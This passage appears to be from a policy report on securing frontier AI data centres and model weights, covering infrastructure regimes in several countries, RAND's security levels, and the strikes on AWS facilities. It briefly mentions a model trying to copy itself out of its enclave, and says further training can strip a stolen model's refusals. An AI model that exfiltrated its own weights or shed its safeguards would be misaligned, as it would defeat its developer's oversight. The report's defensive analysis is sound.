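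CISA has given itself 60 days to begin reviewing its services, 180 days to produce an implementation plan and a year to report on progress. Counted from publication, the 180 days end around 24 April 2027, so any ranking of AI sites that depends on the plan will probably come after that.

In late 2026, the US government still described AI companies as separate from critical infrastructure. A government statement of 2 December, quoted in The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026), called AI developers, cloud providers and chip makers "the key components of the SI ecosystem" ("SI" stands for super intelligence) and then mentioned "our critical infrastructure providers" as a further group. A press statement is not a legal definition, and cloud providers already fall partly within existing critical infrastructure sectors. But the wording fits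 the rest of the record, in which the government mostly asks AI companies to help defend power grids and banks.

### Britain's data centres

The British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, the first addition since space and defence in 2015. The designation covers data centres as a class and has no separate category for AI. Ministers promised the industry a dedicated team of officials to watch for threats, priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre and coordination with the emergency services after an incident. The announcement itself did not impose legal duties on owners.

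Britain has designated data centres as critical infrastructure as a group, but officials decide which of them are individually critical and keep those decisions secret. The public therefore doesn't know whether a particular British data centre that trains or runs frontier models is one of them.

The British definition suits model weights better than the American one. It covers infrastructure whose "loss or compromise" would do major harm to essential services or significantly affect national security, and copying weights compromises them even if nothing stops working. But ministers applied the definition to data centres, so it protects weights only as part of a data centre's contents.

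The British government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to create legal duties. As introduced, the bill covered data centres with a capacity of at least 1 MW, or 10 MW if a company runs the data centre solely for its own business. Operators would have to manage their security risks, notify regulators of a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Regulators could also designate a company as a critical supplier if a cyber incident there could seriously disrupt the services that depend on it. This might let them regulate an AI developer that owns no British data centre.

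Power thresholds work well for finding training clusters. Abilene's 824 MW is 82 times the higher British limit, and any cluster that could train a frontier model would clear both limits easily. They work badly for weight stores. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators to run Kimi K3. Allowing a generous 2 kilowatts for each one:

64 × 2 kilowatts = 128 kilowatts, or about 0.13 MW

That is roughly an eighth of the lower limit. A portable drive holding the same weights uses almost no power. The bill would cover weights in a large data centre but could miss an identical copy in a small office server room, even though either copy would be equally useful to a thief.

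### The European Union's two directives

The European Union (EU) splits the task between two directives from 2022. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers threats such as natural disasters, sabotage and terrorism. It gave member states until 17 July 2026 to identify individual critical entities in 11 sectors. One of these is digital infrastructure, which includes data centres and cloud services. Governments must notify each entity within a month of identifying it, but the directive doesn't require them to publish the names.

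That deadline mattered less for data centres than for railways or waterworks, because the directive exempts digital infrastructure from its main resilience duties and leaves those to the other directive, NIS2. Being named mainly means that NIS2 applies to a data-centre company whatever its size and classes it as an "essential" entity, subject to stricter supervision.

NIS2 regulates service operators, including data-centre and cloud providers that are at least medium-sized, even if no government has named them. Operators must protect their systems and the physical surroundings against all kinds of hazards, including through backups and disaster recovery. After a significant incident, they must send the authorities a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within about a month. NIS2 counts a loss of confidentiality as an incident, so the theft of weights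 from a provider's servers could trigger these reporting duties.

According to the directive's preamble, "data centre service" should not include a data centre that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. A developer that uses its own cluster only to train its own models would therefore seem to fall outside this category, though it might still come under NIS2 for another service it provides.

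If Colossus 2 stood in Europe, it would look like an in-house data centre while SpaceXAI used the whole site for its own training, but like a commercial service once SpaceXAI rented part of it to Anthropic. The rental contract alone would bring SpaceXAI within the rules for data-centre providers, without any change to the building or its turbines.

### Australia's test of who the customers are

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 has included a "data storage or processing" sector since 2021, and it applies to individual assets within that sector. To be covered, an asset must belong to a commercial provider and either serve mainly government customers or handle important data for operators of other critical infrastructure. The provider must also know that the asset is used this way.

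This comes close to treating an asset as critical because others depend on it. An inference site that serves Australian ministries could qualify, but a site where one developer trains its own models would not, however large, unless the home affairs minister used a separate power to declare it critical.

Operators of covered assets must give the government details of ownership and operation for a register, maintain a risk-management programme, and report cyber incidents. They have 12 hours to report an incident that significantly affects the asset's availability, and 72 hours to report other relevant incidents. These include losses of confidentiality, so operators must report the theft of model weights stored in a covered asset.

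Australian law is unusually explicit about secrecy, and the act forbids officials to make the register public. The minister can also declare an asset a "system of national significance", and officials can then require its operator to prepare incident response plans, hold exercises and undergo vulnerability assessments. These declarations are also private, so an AI data centre could have had this status and a tested emergency plan for years without the public being able to find out.

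### China and Singapore

China's regulations on critical information infrastructure, in force since September 2021, cover important networks and information systems in industries such as communications, energy, finance and defence technology. They also cover any others whose destruction, loss of function or data leakage could seriously endanger national security, the economy or the public interest.

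Because the Chinese definition refers to data leakage, a store of model weights could qualify based on what would happen if the weights leaked, even if the store kept working. American law considers only what would happen if an asset stopped working. In China, regulators in each industry identify the systems, notify the operators and report to the Ministry of Public Security. Operators must have their security tested and assessed at least once a year. The regulators don't publish their lists, so the public rules show only that they could have designated a training cluster or a weight store.

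Under Singapore's Cybersecurity Act, the Commissioner of Cybersecurity can designate a single computer or computer system as critical if an essential service in Singapore cannot keep running without it. This is the smallest unit used by any regime here. A training cluster is a computer system under the Act, but no essential service depends on a training run in progress.

In May 2024, Singapore's parliament passed amendments that added several more categories, including two that could matter for AI companies. One covers major providers of cloud and data-centre services. The other covers "entities of special cybersecurity interest", which hold sensitive information or perform functions whose disruption would harm the country. A developer that keeps frontier weights in Singapore could qualify for the second category based on the sensitivity of the weights alone. The government decided not to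 publish the names of these entities, for fear of attracting attackers.

### Frontier models under AI law

Lawmakers have singled out frontier models in AI safety laws. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, which covers both the weights and the machines that hold them. This duty applies whether or not essential services such as hospitals depend on the model. The act also requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk.

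California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework describing how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer. This duty is narrower than the European one but more explicit about weights, and it covers files that fall outside the federal definition of critical infrastructure.

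A federal executive order from June 2026 calls for a system in which companies submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners" (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). The order also created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which AI companies, utilities and banks coordinate the repair of software flaws. Officials will learn from the reviews which models are the most advanced, and could presumably ask where the weights are. But the reviews concern what a model might do after its release, and the clearinghouse exists to protect other companies' software.

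None of these measures amounts to continuity planning. A developer could secure its weights well enough to satisfy the AI Act and still have no second site where it could resume training after a fire. Unlike the infrastructure regimes, the AI laws offer a workable way to define the asset, because the amount of computation used in training identifies a frontier model directly. The megawatts and customer lists used in the infrastructure regimes identify only buildings that might contain one.

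### Coverage compared

The table lists the public rules of the critical-infrastructure regimes. "Indirectly" means the rules could apply to weights because of where they are stored or who holds them.

| Regime | Unit | Singles out training clusters? | Reaches weights? | Duties or help | Are the entries public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | Sector | No | Indirectly, through proposed incident reporting | Voluntary help, reporting once the rules are final | Sectors yes, specific assets no |
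| US systemically important entities | Organization | No | Undisclosed | Priority for information and help | No |
| UK critical national infrastructure | Data centres as a class | No | Indirectly | Priority help, with duties under the 2025 bill | Class yes, specific sites no |
| EU directives | Operator of a service | No, and in-house data centres seem to fall outside | Indirectly | Security, backups, recovery and reporting | No general duty to publish |
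| Australia | Asset | No | Indirectly | Register, risk programme and reporting | No |
| China | Network or information system | No | Possibly, since data leakage counts | Yearly testing and assessment | No |
| Singapore | Computer system, service provider or entity | No | Possibly, as sensitive information | Security and reporting duties | Not for entities of special interest |

No regime in the table publicly singles out frontier training clusters or weight stores. This is clear from the wording of the published rules, but it is much weaker evidence of what governments have actually listed. All six jurisdictions allow officials to designate particular companies or assets without naming them publicly, and US intelligence agencies had a direct order to look for critical points in the AI supply chain.

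Sites where a developer trains only its own models are the most likely to lack any designation. They have no outside customers, so the Australian test and the European rules for data-centre services tend not to cover them, and the American definition probably doesn't either. The British bill is the clearest exception, because it would cover a company's own data centre of 10 MW or more.

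## Protecting model weights from theft

A backup cannot undo the theft of model weights, because the thief still has a copy. A company cannot revoke stolen weights the way it can replace a stolen password. It can only train a better model and wait for the stolen one to become obsolete.

A company may never find out that its model weights were stolen. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. A legal duty to report incidents within 72 hours achieves little if the company doesn't detect them.

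### What a thief gains

A model's weights are the end product of everything its developer spent on chips, data and research. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both of which are now old models. The other things needed to run the model are easier to get. RAND notes that a thief may be able to infer its architecture (the structure it had before training) from the weights, and it estimated the cost of inference at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Three words make about four tokens, so generating a 100,000-word book would cost:

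100,000 × 4/3 ÷ 1,000 × $0.005 ≈ $0.67

That estimate is from 2024, and a large current model may cost more to run, but the cost would still be trivial compared with that of training.

A thief who runs a stolen model on their own chips also escapes the developer's supervision. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could do this because it oversees the system Claude runs on, but a thief running a stolen copy would have no account to ban. Many of a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests are also part of its weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a relatively small amount of further training can remove them without reducing the model's abilities.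 The thief could then give the altered model to anyone.

### What a thief still lacks

Someone who steals a model's weights still needs their own chips to run it. A few dozen chips might be enough to use the model for cyberattacks or weapons research, but not to offer it to millions of customers. This limit matters much less if the thief is a state that already has large clusters.

The thief also gets only one version of the model, and has little of the know-how that the developer's staff can use to train its successor.

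How much a theft matters also depends on what the thief could have had without stealing. Anyone can download Kimi K3, which by Moonshot's own account trails the best closed models overall but beats some of them in certain categories. Developers can also distil a model by training another to imitate its answers, which tends to produce a model somewhat weaker than the original. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), foreign developers have been buying logs of other people's conversations with American models, which makes distillation hard to stop. The gain from stealing the weights is therefore the gap between the stolen model and the best one the thief could download or distil. That gap is large for a major advance and small for a model that rivals are about to match.

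A thief's lack of expertise may become less of an obstacle as models improve. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, say that a primary reason for the strictest protection is to secure a developer that is close to fully automating AI research. A stolen model that could do such research would provide much of the expertise the thief lacked and could help build its own successor. The thief would still need chips for the experiments, but would gain more than a single model that soon goes out of date.

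### RAND's five security levels

The 2024 RAND study introduced a scale for how well a developer protects its weights. Each of its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, corresponds to a class of attacker that the protection should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Kind of protection needed |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Security tools that are available to any technology company |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Well-run corporate security, such as prompt updates and strong log-ins |
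| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access, and interfaces that let staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Most operations by the leading state hacking organizations | Defences against methods that only such organizations can use |
| SL5 | The same organizations' top-priority operations | Isolated facilities, specialised hardware and very thorough staff vetting |

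RAND assigned security measures to each level based on what different attackers can do. Its researchers listed 38 ways to get closer to a company's weights, including hacking, bribery and armed break-ins. They consulted 32 experts and scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Defences against a method start at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for it. Eight of the methods are probably feasible for states but not for criminals, so defences against those start at SL4 or SL5.

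The experts largely agreed about the weaker attackers and disagreed more about the strongest ones, so the upper levels are less certain. Each score also applies to only a single operation. If each operation has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A developer that many groups target therefore needs better odds against each one than the scores might suggest.

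The scale also covers only theft. RAND deliberately left out the integrity and availability of models, so a data centre could reach SL4 without a backup generator.

### How far developers have got

Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024) that no company met SL3. Gekker and colleagues estimated in July 2026 that developers using private money could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years. They thought SL5 would take at least five years and need active support from national security agencies. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, says developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own laptops, though this may have changed since the talk.

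The most detailed work on SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that works with developers' security engineers. It wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, whereas five years from July 2026 would be mid-2031. The dates may differ partly because the Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5, with the slow work already done so that they could implement it within six months of deciding to.

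Thiergart and colleagues wrote the Task Force's first draft standard, which covers only measures that take years to prepare. It places the weights in an enclave, a small, isolated part of a network that is itself disconnected from the outside world. Each enclave must fit in a single building and can run only software the developer has tested and signed.

The draft also includes a physical limit on how much data can leave the enclave. If the limit were one megabit (a million bits) per second, copying out the trillion-parameter model from the first section, which takes up 16 × 10¹² bits, would take about 185 days. The same connection could carry roughly 20,000 words of text a second, which would be plenty for a team of researchers using the model but not for a popular chatbot.

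The Task Force lists three large uncertainties: whether private companies can vet staff well enough, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious training data, and whether long-distance links between sites can withstand a state attacker. The draft includes no measures specifically against a model that tries to copy itself out, although defences against spies would provide much of the same protection.

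### What developers have promised

Gekker and colleagues argue that the leading developers are converging on confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it. Their strongest evidence is Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which specifies confidential computing for the highest-risk models. OpenAI has called for this kind of protection on AI chips, and Anthropic has co-written a white paper on running models this way, but these actions show interest in the technology without committing either company to anything.

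They also say that frontier safety policies require stronger security for models at ASL-4 and above, the upper part of a risk scale that Anthropic devised. They name only one possible measure, confidential computing. The companies wrote these policies themselves and can rewrite them. California's SB 53 requires disclosures that let outsiders notice a change, but it does not require developers to reach any of RAND's security levels.

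### Protection built into hardware

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can use them. Confidential computing decrypts them inside an isolated part of the chip that the rest of the machine cannot read. The chip can also produce a cryptographic proof, called an attestation, of which software it is running. The owner of the weights could check the attestation first and refuse to send them to any machine that fails.

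Cloud companies already sell versions of this, but these products fall short of SL5. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on a separate processor, and vendors don't claim that their commercial products withstand physical attack. Current efforts also focus on inference, according to Gekker and colleagues, although training clusters hold equally sensitive files, including checkpoints.

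A more ambitious idea is the secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computation on them. It would have no operating system and would accept only a few fixed commands, such as a request to answer a prompt. Gekker and colleagues suggest it should slow the model by less than 10%. Leading firms estimate that making such hardware resist a state attacker would take 18 months to four years, and the complete module is probably several years from production. Even a perfect module would not prevent distillation, because a model has to give answers to be useful, and an attacker could train another model on those answers.

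The experts who helped set these research priorities ranked confidential computing fourth for importance and the secure weight module eighth. Neither was among the ten priorities they ranked as most cost-effective, but response plans for AI security incidents were third on that list. A developer that wants better protection soon should probably start with cheaper measures such as these plans.

### The public record of thefts

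Bengio and colleagues found that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND stated that at least one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly, referring to a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model reported in January 2024. These statements can both be true because a leak need not be a theft. Someone who is allowed to have the weights can post them online, and the developer loses control of them just as it would in a theft.

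The breaches reported in 2026 do not clearly change this finding. *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating* (Hart, 2026) describes how unauthorized users apparently gained access to Mythos during a tightly controlled release. Gaining access to a model is different from copying its weights, because the company can cut off access but cannot recall a stolen copy.

Courts and investigators have confirmed other kinds of theft and infiltration. Gekker and colleagues cite a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, and North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get technology jobs in the United States. Neither case is known to have involved weights, but both show that foreign states benefit from insiders at American companies.

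The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. If each weight theft had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, the chance that three thefts would all stay secret would be about 73% (0.9³).

### What governments can supply

Intelligence agencies may know which companies their foreign counterparts are targeting, and how, but developers usually can't see this information because it is classified. Gekker and colleagues want governments to share more of it and suggest that the National Security Agency's AI Security Center could give companies unclassified warnings about the methods that states use.

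Governments can also investigate staff more thoroughly than companies can. Commercial checks cover criminal records and past jobs, whereas a security clearance also covers debts, foreign contacts and travel. Lying during the clearance process can have legal consequences. The draft SL5 standard tries to imitate this with a disclosure form based on the government's own, and repeats the checks every 13 months for the staff closest to the weights. But these checks rely on private sources, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that such vetting is inherently limited.

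A developer can hire a red team, specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission, but Gekker and colleagues say no commercial team can fully simulate an attack by the most capable states. Government agencies could come closer, though they would have to protect their own secret methods while telling the company what to fix. Governments could also fund research on secure hardware. The US Department of Energy's laboratories already have highly secure sites.

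Government involvement does not guarantee security. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organizations that have suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Strict vetting can also slow research and make it harder for a company to attract talented people.

### Whether competition makes firms underinvest

Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls for a national effort to reach the top level. The economic argument for public money is that a developer bears the whole cost of better security but only part of the harm from a theft. Suppose, for illustration, that a set of measures costs $300 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 2%. If a theft would cost the developer $5 billion and everybody else $20 billion, the expected yearly benefits are:

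- to the developer: 3% × $5 billion = $150 million
- to everybody else: 3% × $20 billion = $600 million

The measures are worth $750 million a year in total, but the developer would lose $150 million by paying for them. Competition further discourages the developer from paying, because a rival that skips the measures can spend the money on chips.

One objection to subsidizing security is that developers already have strong reasons to protect an asset worth billions of dollars. Customers in regulized industries are also starting to demand confidential computing, so some security measures help win business. Gekker and colleagues accept this point and describe confidential computing as a possible "race-to-the-top". They also think private money can pay for SL3 and SL4, so they argue mainly for subsidizing SL5.

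Another objection is that subsidies are not the only remedy for underinvestment. If the problem is that careful companies lose ground to careless ones, a law requiring the same security of every developer would remove that disadvantage and leave developers to pay for the security themselves. However, such a law would not provide classified intelligence or government testers, and it could not stop competitors in other countries from gaining ground.

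Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that the recommendations could expand its market. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. Nevo and one of the Irregular authors also helped write the 2024 RAND study, so these sources are not fully independent. The economic argument may still be right, but its conclusion depends heavily on how much harm a theft would do to everyone else, which nobody has measured.

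### What an emergency does to these protections

Many of the strictest protections depend on authorized staff being on site. Under the draft SL5 standard, at least two authorized people must always be present in the protected area, and anyone without the highest clearance needs a constant escort. In a fire, the authorized staff leave, and firefighters and electricians come in. If the few staff who can escort them cannot be reached, managers have to delay repairs or let the crews work near the weights unsupervised.

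The draft also requires two people to approve critical operations on the weights. Under the federal guidance it builds on, organizations should consider the risk of such a rule when safety requires an immediate response. The risk is greater when few people are authorized. If each of three custodians has a 50% chance of being reachable after an evacuation, the chance of reaching at least two is 50%. With six custodians it rises to 89%, but a foreign service then has twice as many people to bribe or threaten. These figures assume that each custodian's availability is independent, which is optimistic if they all live in the same flood zone.

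A company could give other employees temporary access, but proper vetting takes time. The draft allows access before vetting is complete only if extra safeguards are in place. In an emergency, the managers who would normally arrange those safeguards may be busy responding to it.

Moving the weights is even riskier. The limit on outgoing data that would make a theft take 185 days would slow the owner just as much, so the draft requires large transfers to be made on encrypted drives. Someone has to carry the drives, and the building that receives them needs the same protection as the one they left. If an SL4 developer sent its weights to an ordinary rented data centre, they would be only as safe as that data centre. Each extra copy also increases the risk of theft, wherever it is kept.

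Hardware protections can cause problems too. A secure weight module should erase its secrets when it detects tampering, so an accident that looked like tampering might wipe it. Confidential computing can also make incidents harder to investigate, because investigators can't look inside the sealed-off part of the chip. A different kind of safeguard caused a related problem after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to CBS News, the safety limits on leading closed models blocked the company's attempts to analyse the attack, so it used open-weight models for some of the work.

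Companies can avoid many of these conflicts by vetting reserve custodians who live in another region, protecting a second site to the same standard, and testing and signing emergency software before they need it. Gekker and colleagues recommend exercises that simulate incidents such as model theft and clarify who has the authority to take disruptive action. These exercises could also start with a fire alarm, so that managers decide beforehand when to accept a longer outage to keep the weights secure.

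## What can stop a training site, and who has assessed it

A vulnerability assessment is a structured estimate of what could disable or compromise an asset, how easily, and with what consequences. For a training site, it mostly has to cover what the site depends on to run and how long each dependency would take to replace.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Assessors usually consider threat, vulnerability and consequence. The threat is anyone with both the intent and the ability to attack. For storms and floods, the threat is how often they occur. Vulnerability is how easily an attack or accident would disable the site, and consequence is the harm that would follow. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that attackers make a similar calculation, and look for targets that are easy to hit, painful to lose and unlikely to provoke escalation.

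American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes threats to American data centres, including protesters and anti-AI groups attacking generators and other outdoor equipment with homemade explosives. It also describes Chinese state hackers spending ten months inside a small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts. Neither example involved a known frontier training site, but such sites depend on the same kinds of equipment and utilities.

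Fences, guards and cameras at a training site are meant to stop people on the ground and do little against drones. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, notes that cooling units, diesel generators and gas turbines often stand in the open.

When a training site stops, the direct cost is idle chips, at about $0.9 million an hour for the whole Abilene site. An outage in a busy cloud region can cost more. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) cites a five-hour Amazon outage in 2021 that cost the company $34 million in revenue, or nearly $7 million an hour. Lost revenue is not quite the same as the cost of idle hardware, but the gap is large enough to suggest that an hour without training costs less than an hour of cloud outage.

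Multiplying the three factors gives an expected yearly loss. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance each year of somebody attacking the substation that serves Abilene, that 30% of such attacks would succeed, and that the site would then stand idle for six months, at a cost of $3.9 billion:

0.02 × 0.3 × $3.9 billion ≈ $23 million a year

If a spare transformer cut the outage to one month, the expected loss would fall to about $4 million, and the spare would be worth buying if it cost less than about $19 million a year to own and store. But nobody knows the first two numbers. Estimates of how often people will attack are especially unreliable, because attackers can respond to better protection at one site by choosing another. The consequence is easier to estimate and does not depend on guessing anybody's intentions, so replacement times are a good place to start.

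### What a training site depends on

Only the developer can say how long an outage is tolerable. A site with no outside users could stop for a day without harming anyone but the developer, although a day of idle chips at Abilene would cost about $21 million. The table instead shows how long a training run could continue after each kind of loss.

| Dependency | How long a run continues without it | Time to replace it | How sure the figures are |
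|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection and large transformers | As long as on-site power lasts | From two to more than four years for a new transformer | Low, because the estimates disagree |
| On-site generation | Indefinitely if the grid can carry the load, otherwise until batteries run out | Poorly documented | Very low |
| Cooling and water | Minutes without circulation, longer if only the water supply fails | Poorly documented | Low, and the minutes are a rough calculation |
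| Fibre links | Indefinitely at a single site, but not if the run spans several sites | Poorly documented | Moderate for the effect, very low for the repair |
| Chips and spare parts | Until the spares run out | Well over a year for a whole cluster | Moderate, but based mainly on one site |
| Specialist staff | Until a fault needs them | Poorly documented | Very low |

A large power transformer lowers the voltage of a transmission line to a level the site can use. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that losing one could take a data centre offline for months, and that most AI data centres have only short-term backup power. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* estimates in one passage that transformer delivery times have grown from under a year to more than four, and in another that they exceed two years. Both statements can be true, but a planner would need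 to know which to use. The estimates draw on sources from 2023 and 2024, so they may be out of date.

Both figures are for ordering a new transformer. An operator that has a compatible spare, or can borrow one from a utility, could restore power much sooner. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, only two American plants can make new units of the size that the most important data centres need, and China produces over 70% of the world's transformer steel. A 100 MW data centre needs 150 to 200 tons of that steel, compared with more than 50,000 tons of concrete and structural steel, but a shortage can still delay the whole project for years.

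On-site generation helps most when the gas turbines and the grid can each carry the full load. If each were available 99% of the time and they failed independently, the site would lose both for less than an hour a year, compared with about 88 hours if it relied on only one. The failures would not be independent if a winter storm froze gas equipment and brought down power lines. Turbines also need a working pipeline, so a site that runs entirely on its own turbines depends on the gas supply instead of the grid. The turbines' control systems also give hackers another way in.

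Cooling leaves the least time to react. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat. If the chillers at a 100 MW site stopped but the pumps kept circulating a million litres (a million kilograms) of water, and the water could safely warm by 10°C, it would absorb the heat for:

10⁶ kg × 4,200 joules per kg per °C × 10°C ÷ 10⁸ watts = 420 seconds

The water would last seven minutes. At Abilene's 824 MW, the same amount would last 51 seconds. The software would have to stop the run and shut down the chips within that time, because a cooling failure can destroy hardware.

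A cut in the outside water supply is less urgent if the site has storage tanks. The American Security Project reports that large data centres use up to 5 million gallons a day, so a day's reserve could fill more than seven Olympic swimming pools. Sites with sealed cooling systems need much less. Many of the water utilities that serve data centres have few IT staff. In November 2023, Iranian hackers forced a water utility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, to switch part of its system to manual operation. The American Security Project acknowledges that little research exists on the security of these water systems, citing two interviews.

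Users cannot reach an inference site that has lost its fibre connections, even if every chip is working. A training run inside one site can continue without them if its data is already there, but it can no longer send checkpoints elsewhere. If a fibre cut lasts ten hours and a fire then destroys the building, the developer loses at least ten hours of work. A run spread over several sites would stall at once unless another route connected them. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that fibre and power lines often follow the same corridors, so a single storm or construction accident can cut both.

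Operators keep spare chips for routine failures, not for the loss of a building. Meta's Llama 3 training run had nearly eight unexpected interruptions a day. If each had disabled one machine and nobody had repaired any, 100 spares would have lasted about 13 days. A larger cluster would probably use them up faster. Most AI chips come from Taiwan, as Lee notes, so a conflict there could affect every operator's supply of replacements at once.

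Export rules can also delay replacement chips for sites outside the United States. According to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), the Emirati companies G42 and Core42 can buy advanced American chips without an export licence only until 6 April 2027, unless Washington changes the terms. After that, an operator with enough money and an undamaged building could still have to wait for a licence before replacing its chips.

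The published reports mostly discuss staff as a possible source of sabotage or theft. The American Security Project, for example, points out that no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre. The reports contain much less about what happens if the people who can repair the cooling system leave during a war or cannot safely enter the building. The site might run normally without them for a while, but then stay down after a fault they could have fixed in an hour.

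Repairs can happen at the same time, so the site restarts when the slowest one is finished. If the building takes three months to repair and a transformer takes two years to arrive, hiring more builders won't reopen the site any sooner, but having a spare transformer could save up to 21 months. The American Security Project says a fully fault-tolerant data centre duplicates everything, including its AI hardware. For Abilene, that would cost roughly another $31 billion, which is hard to justify when a training run can resume from a checkpoint.

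### The March 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iran's attacks on Amazon Web Services (AWS) provide the best public evidence of what happens when a military strike hits a large data centre. The attacks began on 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran. EnterpriseAM reported that Amazon at first said only that "objects" had caused "sparks and fire". Amazon later confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged equipment there. Several accounts say instead that Iran hit all three.

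Iranian strikes on AWS facilities damaged the buildings and cut power. Fire suppression then caused water damage, according to AWS statements quoted in Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a Czech news article, summarizes an internal AWS document that Business Insider obtained. At the worst-hit building, 14 racks of rental servers were out of action and the attack had affected another five. Water had flooded in and the cooling had failed. A second building had a small fire, and a third had network problems.

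Nineteen racks is few for a large data centre, which can hold hundreds or thousands. Much of the outage therefore seems to have come from lost power, failed cooling and water, and relatively little from drones destroying servers. This evidence is second-hand, and the count may have been incomplete. The document also describes the damage at the second building as indirect, but Amazon said publicly that drones had struck two UAE facilities directly. The location is also unclear, since Centrum.cz places the damaged UAE buildings in Dubai and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* refers to Abu Dhabi.

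### How far the spare capacity helped

AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres, far enough from other zones that a local fire or power cut should not affect them all. The UAE region has three zones. By 3 March, Amazon had lost more than one data centre. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) that day quoted Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, as saying that losing a single data centre would be relatively unimportant to Amazon's operations. His assessment may well be right, but it does not cover the loss of more than one.

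The attack disabled two of the three UAE zones, and TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this defeated backup plans based on spreading work across zones. The third zone kept running customers' existing servers, but MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities* quotes an AWS update saying that customers could not start new servers anywhere in the region. Storage and database services also had high error rates.

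The earlier calculation of spare capacity helps explain why losing a second zone is so much worse than losing one. If *k* of *n* equal zones fail, the others can absorb all their work only if each zone normally uses no more than 1 − *k*/*n* of its capacity. With three zones, an operator can run each at 67% and survive the loss of one, but would have to run each at 33% to survive the loss of two. Amazon has not said how full its zones were, so spare capacity may have been only part of the problem.

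Capacity in other regions helped much more. Careem, a Dubai-based ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its systems overnight and announced a full recovery the next day, according to Centrum.cz. EnterpriseAM moved its website to another AWS region and restored missing data by hand from local copies. AWS had told customers to recover from remote backups, ideally in Europe, and customers without them had a much harder time.

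### How long recovery took

Amazon's estimates of the recovery time grew longer. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes AWS first promising to restore connections in several hours, then saying it would take at least a day. By 3 March the company expected recovery to be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) reported that on 30 April the company expected restoration to take several months.

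The first estimates may have been reasonable for an ordinary fire, but the attacks continued. In Bahrain, AWS reported more drone activity on 24 March, and the disruption of a second zone in April took the whole region offline. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also made heavy electrical and cooling equipment slower and more expensive to deliver.

On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Most customers there had left on AWS's advice before the April outage, but the company said it had exhausted every option for recovering the remaining data.

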